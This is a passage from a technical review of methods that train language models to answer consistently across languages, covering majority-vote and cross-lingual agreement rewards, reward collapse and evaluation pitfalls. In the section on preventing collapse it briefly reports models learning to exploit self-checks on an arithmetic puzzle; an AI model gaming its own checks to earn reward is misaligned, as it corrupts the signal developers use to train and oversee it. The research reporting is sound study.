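An agreement reward also teaches the model to present answers in a form that the script can extract, because an answer that can't be extracted can't match anything. Some of the gain may come from this. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that answer-extraction problems and mistranslated questions drastically affect the gaps that MGSM shows between languages. In one mistranslated question, "every second glass" costs less in the English version, but "each additional glass" does in the German.

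The trained model still beat the English-reasoning prompt by 11.7 points at the largest size and 9.4 at 7 billion parameters, while working in the language of the question. Fine-tuning on long English reasoning came close, at 75.6% for the largest model, but the fine-tuned model reasoned mainly in English whatever the language of the question, and its responses were about twice as long.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct also improved, from 51.2% to 65.5% across ten languages. This matters because even random rewards can improve some base models (Ding, 2026, *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*). A control run with random rewards would show how much of the Qwen gain depends on agreement across languages.

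### Which answers should set the target

Elhady and colleagues compared the three targets on the two smaller models:

| Target | 1.5B, average (%) | 7B, average (%) | 7B, English (%) | 7B, Telugu (%) | 7B, Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1 | 44.2 | 78.6 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Own language | 38.7 | 48.8 | 66.0 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| English | 40.4 | 61.0 | 80.8 | 34.4 | 20.0 |
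| All languages | 40.9 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 24.0 | 17.6 |

The 7-billion-parameter model got most of its gain from answers in other languages, while the smaller model got more than two thirds of its gain from the own-language target. The results for the English and all-languages targets are too close to tell which is better, and more than half of the English target's lead on the larger model comes from Telugu.

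The own-language target lowered the larger model's English score by 12.6 points, while the English target raised it slightly. The two targets are identical for English questions, so the drop must come from training in the other languages, unless it is chance variation between runs. A model that becomes surer of its wrong answers in Telugu, for example, may also get worse in English.

English makes a good target for these models because it starts at least 18 points ahead of every other language at 7 billion parameters. This advantage can disappear on questions about local culture. In *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026) therefore chose the target language separately for each question. They sampled several answers from the model in English and several in the local language, and treated the language whose answers were closer to each other in meaning as more reliable.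 They then translated the most typical answer in that language into the other language and used the translation as training data.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses chosen for consistency raised its accuracy on cultural questions asked in English from 53.6% to 58.9%. Choosing the responses at random gave 55.9%, so about three points came from using consistency. Average accuracy in local languages barely changed (45.7% to 45.9%). Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on Spanish questions about Spain, but fell by more than three points in each of Assamese, Hausa and Sundanese, which had very little training data. This experiment didn't use a reward, but the same rule could pick the target response for one.

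### Unseen languages, and Swahili

Elhady and colleagues also trained on one to three languages and tested on the others. After training on Bengali alone, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 23.8 points in Bengali and an average of 15.6 points in languages it hadn't trained on. The gain in unseen languages was 18.2 points after training on Bengali and French, and 15.2 after training on German, Spanish and Thai. The smallest model gained only 4.0 to 6.2 points.

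The Bengali run helped unseen languages about as much as the full method helped on average, which is odd because it may not have rewarded agreement between languages at all. With one training language, the all-languages target is just that language's own answers, unless English answers were also included. The result is also hard to reconcile with the own-language run above, which trained on all the languages but gained only 4.6 points. A general improvement in how the model presents its answers could explain the Bengali result, but not why the own-language run didn't benefit in the same way.

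Swahili is the clearest failure. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 19.8% to 17.6%, or by five or six problems out of 250. Chance could explain the drop, but there was no large gain in Swahili like those in most other languages.

Better translations of the questions didn't solve this. When Elhady and colleagues trained another copy on a quarter of MGSM's human-translated questions, it scored 21.2% in Swahili on the rest. The model's Swahili is probably too weak to produce right answers often enough for the reward to reinforce them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 31.6% in Swahili, reached 59.2% with the same method.

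### PASMR and how it compares with an answer key

*Align to the Pivot* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MPO's) uses a simpler reward. Its method, PASMR, first teaches a model to translate a Swahili question into English and then answer it in Swahili. In the second stage, the model also answers its own English translation in English. The Swahili response gets a reward of 1 if the two answers match, 0.1 if they differ and 0 if the format is wrong.

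The first stage depends on correct answers, though the second does not use them as rewards. The team had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve GSM8K problems and the larger, stronger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct translate the questions and solutions into nine languages. They kept only examples with correct answers, 2,048 per language, and used half for each stage.

To see what the matching reward adds, they replaced it with a reward for correct answers while keeping the first stage the same. These are the average MGSM scores:

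| Model | Before training (%) | After first stage (%) | Then matching reward (%) | Or correct-answer reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.0 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 57.8 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 61.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

Rewarding matching answers worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers for all three models. PASMR looks slightly better in the paper's main comparison, where it scored 66.9% on Llama against 66.0% for training on correct answers, but the two trained models had different first stages.

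Most of the improvement came before either reward was applied. For Llama, the first stage added 6.9 points and the matching reward added 2.2. When two rewards add so little, their gains are more likely to be nearly equal. On MSVAMP, though, Mistral gained 6.4 points from the matching reward and 2.7 from the reward for correct answers, so the matching reward can sometimes do better.

PASMR also worked with new problems in the second stage. When that stage used arithmetic problems from another dataset, Llama reached 67.0% on MGSM and 74.0% on MSVAMP, compared with 66.9% and 71.3% with the original problems. Mistral did worse on MGSM with the new problems (48.1%).

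### When languages share a mistake

The main objection to all these rewards is that matching answers can both be wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that the answer in the other language matched the English answer 82–98% of the time when the English answer was right and 12–35% of the time when it was wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often English is right. Let a be that share, c the rate of matches when English is right and w the rate when it is wrong. The share of matching answers that are correct is

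a·c / [a·c + (1 − a)·w]

With c = 0.9 and w = 0.25, 94% of the matches are correct if the model solves 80% of the problems in English. That share falls to 71% if the model solves 40% of them, and to 47% if it solves 20%. The reward is therefore most reliable on problems the model can nearly always solve, which are the ones it has least to learn from.

A model's wrong answers in two languages are often the same number, which would seldom happen if its mistakes in each language were unrelated. They match because the same parameters produce both. A model that misunderstands compound interest will probably do so in German as well. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, similarly points out that factual knowledge can transfer very well between languages and still be consistently wrong.

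PASMR adds another source of shared mistakes. Its Swahili and English answers both follow the model's own English translation of the question, so a bad translation can lead both to the same wrong number. Bad translations are common. Giving the trained Llama model the correct English question at test time raised its MGSM score from 66.9% to 75.4%.

Translation errors do a different kind of harm in the method of Elhady and colleagues, which starts from English questions. A bad translation turns the Swahili version into another question, and the reward is then higher for the answer to the English question than for the correct answer to the Swahili one.

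Taking more samples doesn't remove mistakes that the samples share. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its default response and in all 15 random samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, mistakes that varied between samples became much rarer with size, but consistent mistakes stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A detector based on disagreement between samples did no better than chance on the consistent mistakes.

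Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This figure isn't directly comparable with PASMR's 12–35%, but it suggests that comparing answers with a second model's is a better check, because it would catch mistakes that comparing them across languages misses.

### Collapse onto one answer

Rewarding agreement can also make a wrong answer more common as training goes on. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied the one-language case, where a response earns 1 if it matches the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the current probability of that answer. The formula for the best possible model in the first section then gives

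new p = p·e^(1/β) / [p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β = 1, an answer's probability would rise from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues proved that p approaches 1 if the most common answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely. The formula is the same whether or not the answer is correct.

They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward for confidence. On 22 of the problems, the model's default answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

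Training on many problems produced a larger failure. With about 17,000 maths problems and the majority-vote reward, the model at first matched or outperformed one trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while agreement kept rising. He et al. varied the main training settings for five rewards based on the model's own outputs, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, the model trained for about 1,000 steps before getting worse.

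*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave a final answer of 0 to a question about dissolving sugar and to another about the speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct results (68.4 grams for the sugar), but the final 0 earned the full reward because all the model's samples gave that answer.

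Ding explains why this happens with many problems and not with few. Some changes to a model affect one problem, while others, such as a preference for a particular number, affect all of them. With N training problems, each one gets 1/N of the training, so the model settles on separate answers more slowly as N grows. Every problem strengthens a shared preference, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. With a large enough training set, the shared preference becomes dominant before the model settles on separate answers.

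In Ding's simplest version, with two possible answers and three samples per problem, the shared preference grows while the model gives its favoured answer less than about 79% of the time, and shrinks above that level. A model that starts out confident should therefore resist collapse, although Ding warns that this isn't guaranteed in a real network. In experiments with a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

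None of these collapse experiments compared languages. Comparing languages can correct mistakes that the model makes in only one of them, as in the example with 9. But a model that answers 0 to everything agrees with itself perfectly in every language. Using English answers as the target doesn't prevent this collapse either, because Elhady and colleagues compute the target from the model as the model changes. English answers saved from the seed model would stay fixed, but they would keep the seed model's mistakes.

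Elhady and colleagues saw no collapse, but they trained for only 160 steps. They also had to sample close to the model's most likely responses, because more random sampling sometimes made training unstable. Agreement was still rising at the end, which they took as a sign that longer training could help, but this is weak evidence because agreement also rises during collapse.

### Catching it early

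A developer can't detect collapse from the reward alone. The clearest warning is that agreement keeps rising while accuracy on labelled problems falls. About a hundred translated problems with numerical answers are enough to notice a large drop in accuracy.

The speed of the rise is another clue. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared majority-vote training with training on correct answers and found that the share of samples giving the most common answer grew much faster with voting. Developers can also count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated problems. This check needs no labels and would have caught the zeros.

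Falling entropy is a less useful warning because it also happens in healthy training. It fell steadily in the runs by Elhady and colleagues while accuracy improved.

### Ways to prevent it

The simplest precaution against collapse is to train on fewer problems. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. Small training sets suit test-time training, in which a model practises on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. It is unclear whether a question translated into ten languages counts as one problem or ten.

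He and colleagues also trained on 32 problems chosen because the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. Accuracy on other benchmarks still improved. So wrong labels do less harm in small training sets than one might expect, but better scores don't prove the labels were right. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists unrelated rewards and test questions leaked into training data among the possible sources of such gains.

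Choosing a suitable seed model also helps. He and colleagues counted the training steps before each model's reward accuracy fell below 1%, and the models that took the most steps also gained the most from ordinary training on correct answers. This test took less than a fifth of the computation of full training. They call it label-free, but they define reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with correct answers.

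A developer can also check the target before training. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), majority votes remain useful as long as they are more accurate than single answers. For a cross-language reward, the most common answer in the target should be correct more often than a typical Swahili answer on labelled problems. Repeating this check during training would show when this stops being true.

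Other researchers have changed the voting method. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes from reworded versions of a question. On three Qwen models, its voting accuracy stayed stable while the accuracy of plain voting fell sharply. Translation changes a question more than rewording does, so voting across languages might have a similar effect. TTRL-Guard monitors the vote for signs that correct answers are disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes established. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem but leave the reward dependent on the model's own answers.

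Rewarding varied answers across problems is less promising. Ding found that this stopped the small transformer from giving the same answer to every problem, but the model collapsed in a different way and its accuracy still fell.

He and colleagues had more success with problems whose answers are easy to check. They trained two Qwen3 models on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number. A calculator could check such expressions in any language, but they had each model check its own. Reward accuracy dropped after about 200 steps as the models learned to exploit the checks, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

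## Rewarding consistency beyond a single final answer

Advice about saving water or an explanation of inflation has no single final answer that a script can compare across languages, as it can for an arithmetic problem. Two good pieces of advice rarely match word for word, even in the same language, and an explanation can contain dozens of claims, any of which could differ between English and Swahili. A reward for such text therefore needs to measure the degree of agreement. Some researchers compute this from the probabilities a model gives to translated responses, and others from how similar two responses are in meaning.

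### Consistency as a round trip

Liu and colleagues define consistency by comparing two ways of answering a Swahili request. In the first, the model answers directly in Swahili. In the second, a translator puts the request into English, the model answers in English, and the translator translates the answer back into Swahili. Each method gives a probability distribution over Swahili responses. The model is consistent on this request if the two distributions are close enough, as measured by a divergence such as KL.

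The definition doesn't require equal probabilities. Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" but only 0.13 after the same words in German. Vocabulary and the way a model splits words into pieces can cause such differences, even if the model has learned the fact equally well in both languages. The definition therefore allows one distribution to be a sharper or flatter version of the other, obtained by raising every probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This keeps the responses in the same order, so a consistent model that ranks Rome above Paris in English also does so in Swahili.

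PCO turns this definition into a training objective. The reference model π_ref is the original model, and p(y|x) is its round-trip probability of response y. For each Swahili prompt x, PCO looks for the model π that minimises

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · average of log p(y|x)

where the average is over responses that π produces. The second term rewards responses that the original model would also have reached through English. The overall problem is the one from the first section, with β log p(y|x) as the reward and a weight of 1 on the KL term, so its solution has the same form:

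π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · p(y|x)^β / Z(x)

The best model multiplies the original probability by the round-trip probability raised to the power β, where β is the strength of the other language's influence. Each language has its own β.

### A question with two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The original model gives A a probability of 0.4 in Swahili and 0.8 in English.

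| Strengths | A in Swahili | A in English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 for both languages | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 for Swahili, ½ for English | 0.91 | 0.77 |

With both strengths at 1, A gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in Swahili and B gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so A's share is 0.32/0.44, or 0.73. The English calculation multiplies the same numbers, so A's share is also 0.73 there. If A is correct, the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.4 to 0.73 in Swahili but falls from 0.8 to 0.73 in English.

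Giving Swahili a strength of 2 and English a strength of ½ protects English better. In Swahili, A gets 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.256 and B gets 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024. In English, A gets 0.8 × √0.4 = 0.506 and B gets 0.2 × √0.6 = 0.155.

The two languages still agree on the order because the strengths multiply to 1. Let s and e be the original log-odds of A over B in Swahili and English. After training they are

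Swahili: s + β_sw · e

English: e + β_en · s

If β_en = 1/β_sw, the Swahili log-odds are β_sw times the English ones, so the model favours the same answer in both languages. With other strengths, it can favour different answers in each.

Liu and colleagues prove this for any number of responses, but they assume that translation is invertible, meaning that each response has exactly one counterpart in the other language and translating that counterpart back returns the original. With three or more languages, translating through a third language must also give the same result as translating directly. These assumptions are reasonable for "Rome" and "Roma", or for the letter of a multiple-choice option. An essay has many acceptable translations, so the proof doesn't cover it, although a developer could still compute an approximate reward.

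The formula also does not favour correct answers. If B is correct, the unequal strengths lower its probability in Swahili from 0.60 to 0.09.

Training can still raise accuracy because models tend to be less sure when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers averaged 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. A language in which the model spreads its probability evenly has little effect on the product, so the answer depends mostly on the languages in which the model is more confident.

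### Reaching the same solution without new responses

PCO has to sample responses from the model throughout training and translate them. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) instead uses a fixed set of questions and candidate answers that already exist in both languages. For two candidates y and y′, taking logarithms of the solution makes Z(x) cancel, as it does in DPO:

log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − log[π*(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x)] = β log[p(y|x)/p(y′|x)]

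With ready-made translations, the right-hand side is β times the reference model's log-odds between the same candidates in English. DCO trains the model until the left-hand side equals this target. It does the same for English, using a target computed from the Swahili log-odds. In the example, the English log-odds are log 4, or 1.39. With a strength of 1, training raises the Swahili log-odds from −0.41 to 0.98, which corresponds to the probability of 0.73 in the table.

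DCO pairs candidates at random, so nobody has to know which is better. Its targets come from the frozen reference model and don't change during training. These fixed targets should make DCO less prone than majority voting to runaway agreement.

### Results on a general-knowledge exam

Liu and colleagues trained five models on 12 languages together, with every strength set to 1, using MMMLU, the translated exam used for the accuracy table in the first section. They left out Swahili and Yoruba because most of the models were only guessing in those languages.

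They measured consistency with RankC, which compares how the model ranks the answer options in two languages. With four options, agreement on the top choice carries 64% of the weight, and two random rankings would score about 38 out of 100. These are the scores before training and the changes afterwards:

| Model | Before | CALM, no answer key | DCO, no answer key | DPO, with answer key | DPO then DCO, with answer key |
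|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +4.2 | +10.6 | +12.3 | +13.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 73.6 | +3.0 | +6.5 | +6.5 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +0.3 | +2.7 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 72.2 | +1.4 | +5.3 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.9 | +3.0 | +9.4 | +10.1 | +13.8 |

CALM is an earlier method that uses DPO to favour the most common answer across languages. DCO beat CALM on every model and nearly matched or exceeded DPO trained on correct answers. Training with DPO and then DCO gave the highest consistency on every model except Aya, for which DCO alone was better.

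The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, are smaller. Each cell gives English first and then the average of the other languages:

| Model | CALM, no answer key | DCO, no answer key | DPO, with answer key | DPO then DCO, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0 / +4.1 | +4.0 / +9.6 | +7.8 / +13.9 | +7.6 / +13.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | −0.4 / 0.0 | +0.9 / +2.5 | +1.8 / +3.4 | +1.2 / +2.9 |
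| Qwen3-14B | −2.1 / −1.1 | +0.4 / +1.3 | +2.7 / +4.2 | +2.8 / +4.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | −2.2 / −2.1 | +0.5 / +0.5 | +2.5 / +2.5 | +2.7 / +2.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −2.2 / −5.0 | +7.5 / +7.6 | +8.0 / +8.8 | +7.3 / +8.9 |

DCO never lowered accuracy, but it added less than 3 points for three of the five models. Using an answer key raised accuracy more for every model. DCO also benefited from human work, since translators had prepared the questions and one of the four options was always correct.

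Training didn't reach the solution the formula describes. Liu and colleagues calculated that perfectly combining Qwen2.5-14B's languages would give 77.0% accuracy. After DCO, the model scored 76.5% in English but 67.7% in the other languages, where it achieved about half of the possible improvement.

### How far the consistency spreads

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B on 390 questions about microeconomics. Its accuracy on college maths in languages other than English rose from 37.5% to 49.9%. Economics questions can't have taught it that much maths, so it probably learned to handle multiple-choice questions better in those languages, or to apply what it already knew in English to them.

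A later comparison suggests that the format of the questions matters. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had also worked on DCO, tested DCO and three other methods on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. DCO training on multiple-choice questions about common sense raised consistency on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points, but training on fill-in-the-blank facts, such as the country whose capital is Berlin, hardly changed it. Training on exam questions therefore may not make a model's advice consistent.

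Consistency can also rise while accuracy falls. One of the other methods, INCLINE, edits a model's internal representations while it runs. In one test it raised the consistency of Aya-Expanse-8B by 26.5 points and lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, because the model almost always chose the same answer letter.

DCO has a milder version of this problem with weak languages. Liu and colleagues paired English with Swahili and with Yoruba. Anchoring on a language means giving it a strength of 0.1 and the other a strength of 10, so that it changes little. The table shows the changes in points:

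| Setting | English | Swahili | Consistency | English | Yoruba | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strengths | −4.8 | +2.3 | +9.8 | −15.9 | −1.2 | +11.5 |
| Anchored on English | slight rise | +4.2 | +7.2 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +6.0 |
| Anchored on the weaker language | −11.7 | +0.2 | +10.1 | −20.0 | −1.2 | +9.7 |

Anchoring on English was the only setting that improved accuracy in both languages, and it raised consistency the least. A developer who chose the strengths by consistency alone would have picked one of the harmful settings. Liu and colleagues recommend anchoring on whichever language is better and checking the choice on a small validation set.

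They also ran a small trial in English and Chinese that sampled new responses during training, as PCO requires. The models wrote out their working, so the reward applied to longer text. On grade-school maths, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese, and Gemma 3 12B improved by 2.0 points in English and 1.0 in Chinese. Consistency, measured as the overlap between the problems solved in each language, also rose, but it would tend to rise with accuracy anyway. The tests scored only final answers, so they don't show whether the method would improve an essay.

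### Comparing meaning inside the model

*LaCoMSA* (Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen, 2026) trains on free-form responses. Its reward comes from the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers its layers produce from a text. Responses to the same question tend to have similar representations in the middle layers, whatever their language, but they separate by language in the last layers.

The training prompts and main starting model, Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, are those Yang and colleagues used for ICR. The model writes ten responses to each prompt in each of five languages. For a Spanish response y, the method computes s, the average cosine similarity at layer 15 between y and the ten English responses to the same prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

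On this measure alone, an English reply to a Spanish request would score very well. LaCoMSA therefore adds a factor based on layer 31, the last one:

φ = similarity of y to average Spanish − similarity of y to average English

w = σ(0.5 · (φ − s))

reward = w · s

The averages come from the representations of sentences in each language. If a Spanish response has s = 0.8 and φ = 0.3, and an English one has s = 0.9 and φ = −0.3 (invented numbers), the English response has the higher similarity. With the factor, the Spanish response scores higher, at σ(−0.25) × 0.8 = 0.35 compared with σ(−0.6) × 0.9 = 0.32 for the English one.

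Higher-scoring responses become the chosen ones in preference pairs, and the model trains on these with the same combination of DPO and supervised loss as in LIDR. These are the average length-controlled win rates on X-AlpacaEval:

| Method | Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCoMSA | 18.76 | 19.08 | 21.21 | 22.07 |
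| LaCoMSA without the language factor | 12.51 | 6.37 | 9.85 | 7.52 |
| ICR | 16.52 | 18.24 | 20.10 | 22.02 |

The models started at 12.27% and 13.74%. LaCoMSA was ahead of ICR after one round, but the two were nearly level after the second. In Russian, ICR did better on the first model, with 18.1% against LaCoMSA's 14.7%. LaCoMSA is easier to apply to a released model because it doesn't need the earlier version of the model that ICR uses for scoring. But its first model had already been trained on English preferences, so the result doesn't show that the method works without them.

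Without the language factor, the first model learned to answer in English. The share of responses in the right language fell from 80.6% to 20.5% over two rounds, and the model answered almost none of the Spanish, Russian, German or French requests in the language they were written in. With the factor, the share rose instead to 90.8%.

Some of LaCoMSA's gain must come from responding in the right language more often. If only responses in the right language can win, and those responses win at the same rate as before, this accounts for about 1.9 of the 6.4 points gained outside English. The rest would come from better or more typical content.

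The grades on MT-Bench are less trustworthy. Without the language factor, the first model averaged 8.18 out of 10 in Russian after one round, above its 7.23 in English, although only 30% of its responses to Russian prompts were in Russian. The judge evidently took off few points for answering in the wrong language, so LaCoMSA's rise from 6.20 to 7.30 on the same test is weak evidence.

### Choosing one English response as the reference

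LaCoMSA compares each response with all ten English ones, including any bad ones. *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from *CroCo*'s) first picks the English response most similar to the other English responses and uses it as the reference. The model writes 30 responses per language. In each language, the response most similar to the reference becomes the chosen response and the least similar becomes the rejected one.

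CM-Align measures similarity differently depending on the task. For maths, it checks whether the final answers match, and for code, it combines two measures of program similarity. For general requests, it uses a separate embedding model to convert each response into numbers that represent its meaning, so it relies on outside knowledge that LaCoMSA does not use.

On OMGEval, a multilingual set of general requests, these are the average length-controlled win rates against GPT-3.5 Turbo in seven languages:

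| Model | Before (%) | Random pairs (%) | LIDR (%) | MAPO (%) | CM-Align (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.6 | 32.6 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.2 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 32.9 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.1 | 46.9 | 42.7 | 51.2 | 55.3 |

LIDR raised English scores the most but lowered average scores. The smallest Llama model's Spanish score dropped from 27.7% to 7.0%, which supports the earlier suspicion that small models translate too badly for LIDR.

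Using a typical English response as the reference, rather than a random one, accounted for about 40% of the smallest Llama model's gain. With a random English response, the model reached 39.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the embedding measure on maths. The same model's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 57.8%, while rewarding matching final answers raised it to 65.1%. Two solutions can have almost identical embeddings but end in different numbers. In prose, a response with the wrong dose of a medicine could likewise score as nearly identical in meaning to one with the right dose. Rewards based on similarity are probably better at keeping a response on topic and complete than at catching individual factual errors.

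### When responses should differ

All these methods assume that a good response in English is also good in Swahili. Qi and colleagues give a counterexample. Asked whether to leave a tip after a restaurant meal, a model should usually say yes in English and no in Japanese. Suppose it says yes with probability 0.9 in English and no with probability 0.8 in Japanese. PCO with equal strengths would make yes the more likely answer in both languages, with probability 0.69. Doubling the Japanese strength and halving the English one, which protected English in the earlier example, would raise the probability of yes in Japanese to 0.95.

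Models already make many such distinctions. Jain and Chopra translated responses from other languages into English and found that a judge could still identify the culture behind most of them. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses in six languages and found that only the German replies to people in distress named a national crisis service. Training the German replies to resemble the English ones could remove their most useful line. It would be better if replies in every language named a suitable service.

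Researchers disagree about where consistency should apply. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes one group that treats any difference between languages as an error and another that wants answers to fit the patient's setting. Both can be right, depending on the question. A drug's effect doesn't depend on the patient's language, but its brand name and whether it needs a prescription depend on the country.

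So far, tests have found little damage. Qi and colleagues trained models with DCO on questions that have the same answer everywhere, then tested them on questions about particular places. On fixed-choice questions, accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. On 100 questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese, accuracy changed by half a point or less in each language. Scores on open-ended questions about everyday life dropped more, by up to 4.3 points outside English, though most changes were much smaller.

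This is only limited reassurance, because the training data contained no questions like the one about tipping. DCO's effects spread poorly to other kinds of question, which limits the harm as well as the benefit. A developer who trained on real users' requests would apply the reward directly to questions that need different answers in different languages.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) comes closest to allowing for such differences. It counts a difference as a fault only when the user's identity is fixed. For example, if a model knows that a user is British, it shouldn't suggest Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. The paper's method, C-3PO, asks the same multiple-choice question in eight languages and uses DPO to favour the most common answer.

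When the prompt stated the user's nationality, C-3PO raised agreement between languages by 0.05 to 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched the stated nationality 43.1% of the time after training, down from 49.9%, and its accuracy on cultural knowledge fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. The two other models lost much less or nothing, and a softer version of the method recovered most of Llama's losses. The training questions named no country, so C-3PO may also teach a model to give one answer where several are appropriate. Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where a stated identity makes clear which culture's answer the user expects.

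None of these methods can identify which questions should have different answers. A classifier might help, since Qi and colleagues found that a simple one could separate questions with universal answers from those with local ones, using either their wording or the model's internal representations. They warn that it may be relying on superficial differences between the two sets, and they didn't test it for filtering training data. With DCO, a developer could also set the strength to zero for local questions, which would leave the original answers unchanged.

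A simpler remedy is to put the country in the prompt. Language doesn't reliably indicate location, since a tenant who asks in Spanish how much notice to give could live in Madrid, Mexico City or Miami. Once the question names Mexico City, the correct answer is the same in every language, and a consistency reward is safe to use.

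## Measuring whether the trained model has improved

GPT-4 preferred Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's 14.72% of the time before LIDR training, 20.86% after one round and 22.18% after two. After correcting for GPT-4's bias toward long responses, the figures are 13.74%, 17.59% and 16.79%, so the second round doesn't look worth running.

A win rate can rise for several reasons that have little to do with better answers. These tests each catch a different one:

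| Step | What to do | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Language identification | Count the responses in the required language, before and after training | The model only learned which language to answer in |
| 2. Length-controlled comparison | Rescore the win rates as if both responses were equally long | The model only learned to write more |
| 3. Second judge | Repeat the comparison with a model from another developer | The gain depends on one judge's tastes |
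| 4. Native tests | Use requests that speakers wrote in the language | The gain is limited to translated requests |
| 5. Native-speaker ratings | Have speakers compare responses without knowing which model wrote them | The judges share a bias, such as a liking for translated style |
| 6. Unseen languages and tasks | Test on material unlike the training data | The model learned the form of the training examples |
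| 7. General knowledge | Rerun standard exams | The model lost other abilities |

### Check the language first

In the first round of LIDR, Russian and German accounted for 75% of the length-controlled gain. The seed model probably scored low in these languages in large part because it answered in the wrong language. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family, had a raw win rate of 32.6% in Spanish and 25.2% in French, but only 9.1% in Russian and 9.5% in German. A model that large is unlikely to write German so much worse than French, so it probably answered many German requests in English, which the judge's instructions treat as a fault.

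A developer can separate the two effects by recomputing the win rate on requests that both the seed model and the trained model answered in the right language. Yang and colleagues give off-target rates only for maths problems, so readers can't do this for LIDR's win rates from the published figures.

### What the length correction changes

The correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the tested model wins with probability

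σ(q + b · d)

where d measures how much longer its response is than the baseline's, b is the strength of the judge's liking for length, and q is everything else. The length-controlled win rate is what the formula gives when d is zero.

The correction can reverse a ranking. By raw win rate, the LIDR-trained model (22.2%) beats the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (16.4%), but with the correction, GPT-4 scores 29.8% and the LIDR-trained model 16.8%.

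The older GPT-4 loses on the raw measure mainly because the judge marks down its shorter answers.

These are LIDR's results in full, from the later paper in which Yang and colleagues compared it with ICR:

| Language | Raw win rate: before → round 1 → round 2 (%) | Length-controlled: before → round 1 → round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 24.90 → 30.11 → 34.09 | 23.48 → 26.10 → 27.12 |
| Spanish | 18.08 → 21.82 → 21.21 | 17.52 → 18.78 → 15.91 |
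| Russian | 7.81 → 18.01 → 19.25 | 6.37 → 14.23 → 13.53 |
| German | 8.65 → 16.87 → 16.02 | 7.74 → 14.36 → 12.17 |
| French | 14.18 → 17.51 → 20.34 | 13.58 → 14.49 → 15.24 |
| Average | 14.72 → 20.86 → 22.18 | 13.74 → 17.59 → 16.79 |

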